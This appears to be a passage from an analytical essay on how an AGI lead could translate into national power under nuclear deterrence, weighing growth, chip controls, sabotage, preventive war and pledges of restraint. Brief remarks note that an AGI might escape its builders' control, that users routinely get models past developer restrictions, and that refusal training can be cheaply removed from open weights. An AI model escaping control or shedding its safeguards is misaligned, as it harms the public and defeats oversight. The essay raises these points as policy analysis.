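Forethought thinks the most serious objection is that technology spreads. Suppose American companies sell advice from superintelligent AI to German manufacturers. The AI tells German workers how to build better robots, and Germany then has both the robots and the means of making more. To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that make America richer, including sales to friendly democracies. Forethought tentatively concludes that one country could outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology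 from spreading. It thinks a more likely outcome is that America and its allies outgrow authoritarian countries by extending today's chip controls.

RAND has simulated whether a lead of 3 to 24 months could grow into a lasting economic gap. In about half of its 4,000 runs, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. This happened in 46 percent of runs with a 3-month lead and fast-moving investment, and in 62 percent with a 24-month lead. However long the lead was, the two economies converged in about a fifth of runs.

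In 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, RAND had assumed that a technological lead speeds up further progress, as in an intelligence explosion. It drew the strength of this effect uniformly from a range that is five-eighths positive, so roughly 2,500 runs included the effect and 1,500 didn't. About 78 percent of the runs with the effect reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of those without it. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about how likely such a gap is, but it shows that the likelihood depends mostly on whether AI progress accelerates itself.

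Other estimates are far lower. A separate RAND simulation for 2025 to 2045 suggests that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Even a hundredfold gap would not automatically give the leader power over a nuclear rival, and RAND says its result is "not a claim about coercive dominance". Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility of other countries attacking to stop the leader. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thinks even a small nation could outgrow the rest, but only if it has a long enough head start and nobody attacks or blockades it.

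### Supplying the AI that others use

Companies in the leading country might run the AI in hospitals, banks and ministries around the world. Customers that no longer have staff to do the work the AI now does would suffer if the supplier withdrew. The supplier's government could threaten to cut those customers off, or make access conditional on not buying from a rival.

The economist Albert Hirschman described this kind of power in 1945, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. A country gains influence over its trading partners when they need the trade more than it does. Suppose that losing its AI supplier would cost a country $1 billion a month until it found another. To avoid being cut off, the country might make concessions worth up to $24 billion if switching takes two years, but only up to $1 billion if switching takes a month.

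Chinese companies have made switching easier. The Cipher Brief's article says people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 models from them. It also says Chinese open models are becoming the usual basis for national AI projects in poorer countries. Nobody can take back weights that a country has already downloaded. This limits both American and Chinese power, because Beijing can't cut off those users either. Beijing would have more power over countries that relied on data centers run by Huawei or Alibaba.

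A supplier can also lose much of this power by using it. After China withheld rare earths from Japan in 2010, Japan paid to develop other sources. If a supplier suddenly cut off one country's AI, other countries would probably look for a second supplier, even if they had no quarrel with the first.

The rival is a poor target for a cut-off because it has its own AI. Third countries matter to the competition mainly because they can adopt the leader's rules, join its export controls, or stop buying from the rival's companies. RAND's simulations suggest that limiting a competitor's access to foreign markets slows it less than restricting its hardware and research. In the simulations, the follower could act once the leader was five times as rich. Without an intelligence explosion, a medium-strength package aimed at hardware and research prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of runs, while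 limiting the leader's foreign markets did so in about 15 percent. With an intelligence explosion, the figures were 6 percent and less than 1 percent. Since the simulations tested a follower restraining a leader, they are only indirect evidence about a leader restraining a follower.

### The seven routes compared

In the table, "required" means a country can't achieve that victory without the route, and "sufficient" means the route is enough if it succeeds. "Survives" means the route still works against a rival with a secure deterrent. An asterisk marks a judgment that rests mainly on history or measurement. The other judgments rest on argument, analogy or simulation.

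| Route | Monopoly | Veto | Hegemony | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming strike | Helpful for making it permanent; blocked | Required to end a program by force; blocked* | Required for total hegemony; blocked* | Helpful but dangerous; blocked |
| Conventional superiority | Helpful; partly survives | Helpful; mostly blocked | Helpful; survives on regional issues* | Helpful, especially for allies; survives* |
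| Faster growth | Helpful; survives | Helpful for delay; survives | Helpful; partly survives | Helpful; survives |
| Sabotage | Helpful; survives if covert | Sufficient for delay; survives if covert* | Irrelevant | Helpful; survives if covert |
| Denial of chips | Required for more than a short monopoly; survives* | Sufficient for delay; survives* | Helpful on minor issues; survives | Helpful; survives |
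| Control of widely used AI and standards | Irrelevant | Slightly helpful; survives | Sufficient for rule-setting; survives | Helpful; survives |
| Negotiated limits | Irrelevant | Required for a lasting cap; survives* | Irrelevant | Helpful; survives* |

Every cell in the first row is "blocked" by definition, since a deterrent that an attacker can destroy isn't secure. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* notes that besides destroying the weapons, the attacker has to prevent the defender from launching them on warning. A disarming strike is necessary but not sufficient for total hegemony. Weisiger notes that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons, so even a country with the only working arsenal might not get its way in everyday disputes.

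Conventional military superiority helps a country gain a monopoly mainly because the country could use it to protect or seize places that make advanced chips, such as Taiwan. It also helps a country seeking a veto by making air strikes on data centers more effective, but it does not make nuclear retaliation less likely.

Sabotage is irrelevant to hegemony because a government can't easily bargain with something it denies doing. It can offer to lift export controls in return for a concession, but offering to stop wrecking training runs would mean admitting to the sabotage. Sabotage might still help other routes work by weakening the rival.

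Chinese laboratories are only months behind despite the chip controls, but that doesn't mean chips are unnecessary for a monopoly. The controls are leaky, and without them the gap would probably be smaller. A leader could have a monopoly of a few weeks or months without denying anyone chips, so the entry applies only to longer monopolies.

Selling AI widely does not help a monopoly and may shorten it, because rivals can use a model's outputs to copy it. Selling widely also conflicts with the growth route, because customers learn from what they buy.

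Negotiated limits are irrelevant to hegemony because a treaty that one side dictates isn't negotiated. A lasting cap requires them only because the rival has a secure deterrent. The winner of a war can impose inspections on a country that has no such deterrent, as happened in Iraq after 1991.

No route in the table is required or sufficient for security. A country's safety depends first on its own deterrent and on the kind of resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend. The ability to disarm a rival would remove the greatest danger, but a rival that saw that ability coming might strike first.

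The growth row and the row on widely used AI have no asterisks. The evidence for them comes from simulations, trade in other goods and commercial forecasts. The starred military and diplomatic entries are better supported, but all of their evidence comes from a world without AGI.

### Five demands on a nuclear rival

Suppose state A has AGI and state B, which has a secure deterrent, will have it in 18 months. If AGI raises annual growth from 5 to 30 percent, A's economy will have gained 38 percent on B's by the time B catches up. If AGI adds only 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, A's economy will have gained about 6 percent. A new weapon that takes a year to test and deploy will give A an advantage for six months. During the 18 months, A makes five demands.

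A first tells B to buy its AI systems. A can enforce this through its role as a supplier and its large market, for example by putting tariffs on B's goods. If B refuses, it risks losing exports and using worse systems for a year and a half. B may well let its private companies buy A's systems but keep them out of its army and ministries, where they could spy or fail on command. A's threat stops being believable when a trade war would hurt A more than losing the sales. If the sales are worth $10 billion a year to A and the tariffs cost it $50 billion, B can wait. A may not even want B to have its best system, because B would learn from it.

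The second demand is that B accept limits on the chips it imports and on the AI systems it exports. A can enforce the import limit by denying B chips, which requires the cooperation of A's allies but not of B. The export limit is harder to enforce because A has to persuade B's customers, and B can offer them low prices or models they can download. B risks a slower program and fewer foreign sales. A loses credibility once B can hold back something A needs, such as rare earths, or once A would have to punish friendly countries for buying from B. For example, few people would believe A if it threatened to bomb a third country's data center for using B's software.

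A's third demand is that B admit inspectors to its data centers, and no route can force B to agree. A can punish a refusal with tighter chip controls and covert sabotage, which could mean B gets AGI in two or three years instead of 18 months. B may prefer that delay to revealing its secrets to inspectors who might also be choosing targets. A can't credibly threaten open missile strikes, because B could respond in kind or with nuclear weapons. Sabotage is also a poor way to get B to agree, because B would have to believe that A will stop once the inspectors arrive.

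The third demand is much easier for B to accept if A opens its own data centers too. Delaney points out that a country sabotaging its rival's AI while racing ahead with its own would probably provoke escalation, and that a country worried enough to sabotage should also be willing to slow down. A would then get its inspections through negotiated limits and have to give up some of its lead.

Next, A demands that B abandon a territorial claim. If an ally of A holds the territory, A can use conventional superiority to make an invasion fail. B then risks losing ships, aircraft and prestige if it attacks, but loses nothing by keeping its claim. For decades, American forces could probably have defeated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, yet Beijing never renounced its claim. If B holds the territory, A has to take it by force, and its threat becomes much less believable as the fighting gets closer to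 B's home bases. An island with a small garrison might fall, as in the Falklands, but a province with millions of B's citizens would be much harder to take.

B can also deliberately make a confrontation more dangerous. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explain that American leverage over Russia has limits because Moscow can always increase the risk of nuclear escalation or a nuclear accident over matters that Russians care about enough. B would still have that option despite A's better drones.

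The last demand is that B change its government. A could stop trading with B, support its opposition and flood it with propaganda. B's leaders risk a poorer country and more unrest if they refuse, but if they give in, they lose power and perhaps their lives. By the earlier formula, A will accept a 10 percent risk of war if a new government in B is worth 11 to it and nuclear war would be a loss of 99. If B's leaders think losing power is as bad as nuclear war, they will accept a 50 percent risk. A's threat to invade is therefore not credible from the start.

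The demand would be difficult even if B had no nuclear weapons. Weisiger observes that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military power. He also expects people to resist a message more strongly if they suspect it is a foreign AGI's propaganda. The main exception would be an AGI that could turn B's officials or public against their own government, but nobody knows whether persuasion on that scale is possible.

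### What a secure deterrent leaves within reach

The routes that still work when B has a secure deterrent mostly don't require B to give anything up. A can refuse to sell chips, set rules for its own customers, defend an ally and secretly sabotage machines even if B objects. The deterrent obstructs A when A needs B to open its buildings, withdraw from its own land or replace its leaders.

This supports the hypothesis that a secure deterrent still allows a temporary monopoly, a delaying veto, rule-setting and security, but prevents a forced permanent veto and full hegemony. However, the hypothesis leaves out single-issue hegemony. A might make B give way on a distant dispute that B regards as vital but not worth a nuclear war. A may also not be secure, because it still faces cyberattacks and might lose control of its own AGI.

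A peaceful route to a permanent veto also looks doubtful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that attacks on data centers would slow AI progress but wouldn't end it, because algorithms and hardware would keep improving and eventually nobody would need a huge data center to go beyond the present frontier. Chip denial has a similar weakness.

The Lowy Institute article on nuclear deterrence describes the winner's monopoly on AGI as almost endless. In the invented case, getting there first would alone give A a monopoly for only 18 months, because B would then have AGI too. To keep its monopoly, A would have to stop B within that time, which B's deterrent makes very dangerous.

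The hypothesis is most likely to fail if A's industry grows too fast for B's deterrent to stay secure. Forethought estimates that robots and factories would at first double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, A would have 2.8 times as many after 18 months, which would hardly be enough to find every submarine and stop every missile. Forethought considers monthly doubling possible if technology advances very quickly. A's industry would then be about 262,000 times as large (2^18) by the time B had AGI, and A might be able to build defenses and submarine hunters in numbers B hadn't planned for.

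## Whether a limited victory can stay limited

In the hypothetical case, state A has AGI to itself for 18 months and then must coexist with a rival, B, that has it too. If monopoly, veto, hegemony and security are separate goals, A can benefit from its temporary monopoly without pursuing the other three. But some people see them as successive stages, and expect a country that reaches the first to feel tempted or forced to pursue the rest. If they are right, a race advocate who asks only for a monopoly is asking for more than he realizes, and rivals should prepare for hegemony whatever he says.

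### Arguments for the ladder

During an 18-month monopoly, A can attack B's program with tools that B can't match. A loses that opportunity when the monopoly ends, so a government that had no plans to attack in the first month may well have some by the fifteenth.

If A can only delay B, it has to keep repeating the sabotage, and the risk of war accumulates. Suppose each round sets B back by a year and carries a 5 percent risk of war. After three rounds, the chance that A has started a war is about 14 percent, and B is still trying. A therefore has a reason to use the time it has gained to get something more permanent, such as a veto that B can't escape.

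A permanent veto, in turn, is close to hegemony. A veto is defined as covering only AI, but by the time B is near AGI, the same data centers may also run its banks, hospitals and much of its army. If A can switch them off, it can threaten to do so in a dispute over trade or territory. To end a nuclear power's program by force, A would first have to disarm it, and could then dictate almost anything to it. A might choose to stop at AI, but B would be relying on A's restraint. This argument is much weaker for the milder vetoes. The United States already denies China some chips, and that has not given Washington a say over Chinese territory.

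The remaining argument starts from A's fear of B. If A's leaders think B would use a lead to take permanent control of everything, they will see a tie as only a stage before somebody wins, and a treaty as safe only until B breaks it. Aschenbrenner reasons roughly this way when he expects somebody to dominate and wants it to be a coalition of democracies. The fear also spreads to B, because if its leaders learn that A considers only total victory safe, they have to expect A to try for it, even if they would have been happy with a tie. But A could protect itself with a secure deterrent instead of dominating B, so this argument works only for people who think no deterrent will stay secure.

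### Reasons to stop climbing

A decisive advantage need not be overwhelming, because a state that is sure to win a confrontation may still lose cities in it. Even without retaliation, a war would interrupt the leader's growth. If A's economy is growing by 30 percent a year, a war that stops growth for one year leaves the economy 23 percent smaller in every later year than it would have been. A might prefer to trade with B and get richer.

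Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add loss of reputation as a reason to stop at a limited victory. They think that having to rule as a "tyrannical global hegemon" could be much worse for the United States than peacefully outgrowing its adversaries, though they doubt that this alone would reassure anyone. At least one government has stopped at a limited victory before, since the United States let its atomic monopoly end without attacking the Soviet program.

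Growth is only partly reassuring because it can move a leader from a limited victory toward dominance without anyone deciding to seek it. If A's industry grows large enough that disarming B would take only a small share of its resources, the expense no longer holds A back.

A secure deterrent sets a more definite limit on how far A can go. While B has one, A can have a temporary monopoly and delay B's program, but it can't then force B to accept a cap or give up its program, because neither of those removes B's missiles. A might still win a dispute over a distant island, but it can't go on to choose B's government.

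People disagree about whether one victory leads to the next largely because they disagree about whether nuclear deterrence will hold. Someone who expects B's missiles to keep working can treat the four victories as fairly separate goals, while someone who expects superintelligence to disable those missiles has good reason to think that a monopoly will lead to further victories.

### Two states that want only security

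Even if no state wants more than a limited victory, a security dilemma can cause trouble because one state's precautions can look to others like the first step toward a broader victory.

Suppose countries A and B both want only to be left alone. A is six months ahead in AI, but it can't measure B's progress exactly, so its officials decide a 12-month lead would be safer. They tighten chip controls and put more public money into data centers. B's officials see a country that was already ahead trying to get further ahead. They move their laboratories underground and send more spies to A's laboratories, which A's officials take as proof that they were right to worry.

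How much B should conclude from A's behavior depends on what B thinks a peaceful A would have done. Suppose B initially sees a 30 percent chance that A wants hegemony, and assumes that a hegemonic A would certainly use chip controls to extend its lead. If B understands that it looks threatening to A, it might think there is an 80 percent chance that a peaceful A would do the same. Seeing the controls then raises B's estimate that A wants hegemony only to 35 percent. But B knows that it has no hostile intentions toward A, and may assume that A knows this too. B will then see no reason for a peaceful A to want a longer lead, and might put the chance that a peaceful A would impose the controls at 10 percent. Seeing the same controls would then raise B's estimate to 81 percent.

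Governments easily make this mistake because they know their own intentions much better than they know how they look from outside. Talk of a race can make it worse. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The dilemma is that A's suspicions could also be correct, and A would see much the same spies and underground laboratories either way.

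### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* tries to show that the race advocates' own premises count against racing. For the sake of argument, it assumes that the first state with superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival.

If both assumptions hold, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of this:

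- China hasn't grasped what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to.
- The United States keeps its progress secret. But the data centers, the power they use and the people who work there are very hard to hide.
- China expects to win the race itself. But then the race is so close that the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

Spying creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the United States won't get far ahead, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

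An American project that avoided war could still lose control of its AI, because a system that improved fast enough to defeat every other army and AI would be especially hard to control. If its builders did control it, they might use it to seize power at home, so a victory meant to be only over foreign rivals could also become one over the winner's own citizens.

Katzke and Futerman therefore see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, both get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (The paper's table, read in the usual order, reverses these last two numbers, but the text makes the intended order clear.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p*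 is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why they think inspections could be good enough even if they are far from perfect.

But that threshold depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2, compared with 10 for a mutual halt. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would also halt. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, the model in the title of RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. A race advocate who thinks that Americans would probably keep control of superintelligence, and of their own government, will not accept that winning alone is worth only a fifth as much as a mutual halt.

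Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows what an agreement would have to achieve. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead. If inspections could reduce the chance of China building it to below 10 percent, the same government would hold back, even though it still cares only about survival.

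One reply is that most race advocates don't need such strong premises. Someone who expects AI to strengthen armies gradually can want a general technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman say need not involve a race to superintelligence. They are arguing against people like Aschenbrenner, who do expect complete dominance.

A harder problem is whether inspectors could recognize the forbidden project. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because it would need the largest data centers and would not yet be part of the economy. But several American companies openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. They sell each model they make along the way, so inspectors would have to decide which model was the last one permitted.

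### Who would attack, and when

States sometimes attack preventively, fighting now because they expect to be weaker later. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, like Katzke and Futerman, mostly expect the state that is behind to do this. Burdette and Demelash (2025), however, examine three scenarios in a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They think war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

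This supports the first step of the ladder. It is also plausible, because a laggard would have to risk a war by attacking data centers over what a rival's next model might be able to do. A leader that already had AGI would know what it was about to lose, and could use the AGI to plan the attack. It would still have to fear nuclear retaliation, so it would probably prefer sabotage to bombing.

Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, summarizes another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In its framework, the risk of an attack depends on how leaders expect the balance of power to shift, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think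 these will come quickly and last. The newsletter points out that this puts experts in an awkward position, because telling politicians how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that there will be a preventive war. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over something that looks as harmless as training a computer program. But the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also fear that a crisis over Taiwan could more easily turn into a war if both sides were racing.

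Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the risk of war is compatible with Katzke and Futerman's argument, which is about what would follow if governments believed AGI would give a decisive advantage. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that governments come to believe this, and a 40 percent chance of war if they do. The overall chance of war from this belief is then 4 percent. Burdette and Demelash could reasonably call that low, while Katzke and Futerman would emphasize the 40 percent. The 4 percent should not much reassure a race advocate who is trying to persuade every government that AGI will be decisive, because persuading them would raise the 10 percent.

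### Could a leader promise restraint?

If the problem is that other countries fear what the leader will do, the leader could promise not to do it. Patell and Guest define restraint as a decision not to threaten the survival of other countries, even when AI would make it easy to do so. They consider how the United States could get its adversaries to believe such a promise.

The promise has to bind a future government that will be far more powerful than the one making it. Its leaders may be different people, or the same people with larger ambitions. China also has reason to doubt the promise because, as Delaney notes, the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments it saw as challenging its core interests.

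Public pledges work mainly because breaking them is embarrassing. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if the United States gains from it, and a country that dominates the world has little to fear from foreign disapproval. Spending money to prove good intentions isn't much better. A state that secretly plans to dominate its rivals gains even more than a peaceful one by avoiding an attack while it prepares, so it will spend just as much to look harmless.

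Congress could make pledges somewhat stronger by demanding a say before any first strike, though much would depend on the wording. A bill proposed in 2014 covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were expected to last more than a week. An attack with drones and computer viruses might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Patell and Guest also suggest telling more members of Congress about secret weapons derived from AI, but warn that announcing this could make China think such weapons are coming.

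Limits built into the AI would be harder to ignore than limits announced in a speech. American companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that describes how a model should behave, much as Delaney suggests, and train the model to refuse to help with conquest. But at present, users often get models to do things their developers have forbidden, and anyone with the weights can cheaply train the refusals away. An AI that refuses to plan an invasion might still invent a material or an engine that makes one possible. The rule would also have to pass from each generation of AI to the next. Patell and Guest point out that fixing an AI's goals so firmly would make mistakes harder to correct, and that somebody could use the same method to lock in bad goals.

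Sharing access is more convincing when the leader can't take it back. The leader can cut off online access at any time, whereas handing over the weights would end its monopoly. Patell and Guest propose something in between, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Losing them would be a real penalty, but the United States might be able to take them back by force, and a loss that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country with AGI. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this now.

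Inspectors would have to verify that the AI systems they had seen couldn't or wouldn't help to destroy another country, and that no others were hidden. The second task is especially hard because it means tracking large numbers of chips across the whole country. More generally, Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to help an attacker.

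These obstacles are greatest if the rival is certain that the leader will soon be able to destroy it. In practice the rival would probably be unsure, which makes a modest promise more useful. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 percent chance that AI can provide such power at all, a 50 percent chance that the United States is on track to get it, and a 40 percent chance that Washington would then use it to destroy the Chinese government. The chance of all three is 10 percent. If Beijing would risk a preventive attack only when that combined chance is above 8 percent, the United States has to lower the 40 percent to 32, and some pledges, laws and partial inspections might do that. If Beijing were certain about the first two conditions, the United States would have to lower the 40 percent to 8. The promise also need not last forever if China expects to catch up in a few years.

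### What a rival could watch for

China and the United States could also judge each other's aims by what each builds. A choice about what to build is informative if a state seeking hegemony would be much more likely to make it than a state seeking security. Extending a lead in AI is weak evidence because both kinds of state might do it.

Spending on tracking submarines is a better sign, depending on where the sensors are. A country that listens for submarines near its own ports and shipping lanes is probably protecting them. A network that follows every missile submarine from the moment it leaves a rival's base threatens the part of the rival's deterrent that is hardest to destroy. Suppose a state seeking hegemony is three times as likely to build such a network as one seeking security. A rival that thought there was a 30 percent chance the state sought hegemony should then raise its estimate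 to 56 percent. It still shouldn't be certain, because a frightened state may also want to limit the damage if war comes. In the 1980s the US Navy openly planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines in a war, and its leaders considered this defensive.

Missile defense is harder to interpret. Suppose A has 100 interceptors, each with an even chance of hitting its target. If B launched 600 warheads, about 550 would get through, so the defense looks almost useless. But if A had first destroyed all but 20 of B's warheads, it could fire five interceptors at each, and the chance of stopping all 20 would be about 53 percent. The same interceptors would also suit a country worried only about 20 North Korean missiles. B therefore has to assess A's missile defense together with A's ability to find submarines and mobile launchers. B has much more reason to worry if A has both than if A has only one.

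The superpowers once accepted this reasoning. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American proposal to limit missile defenses because he thought it was moral to defend one's people, but five years later the two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defenses. The United States withdrew from it in 2002. In January 2025 Trump ordered a missile shield, later named Golden Dome, against attacks by peer rivals as well as smaller states. China has reason to see this as a bad sign, although a government that only wanted to protect its cities might order the same thing.

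Other choices are cheaper to observe.

| Choice | Fits security better | Fits hegemony better | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the lead | Naming a lead that would be enough | Always wanting a longer one | Fear can also make a state want more |
| Trade restrictions | Covering AI chips and weapons technology | Extending to medicine, energy and ordinary industry | Chip controls slow civilian industry too |
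| Inspections | Accepting the ones it asks of others | Demanding them only of the rival | It may have data centers that inspectors don't know about |
| Cyber spending | Repairing software and adding backups | Preparing attacks on command systems | Attack tools are secret, so rivals mostly see the repairs |

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, with its emphasis on resilience, fits the security column well. American policy as a whole is more mixed. Qian found that people in Washington couldn't say how large a lead would be enough, which a Chinese official would probably find alarming. On the other hand, Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on chips. A government determined to dominate China through AI would be unlikely to sell it Nvidia's H200 chips.

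B can see sensors and interceptors under construction, but a program for blocking launch orders might exist only on a few computers, so B can't conclude much from not finding one.
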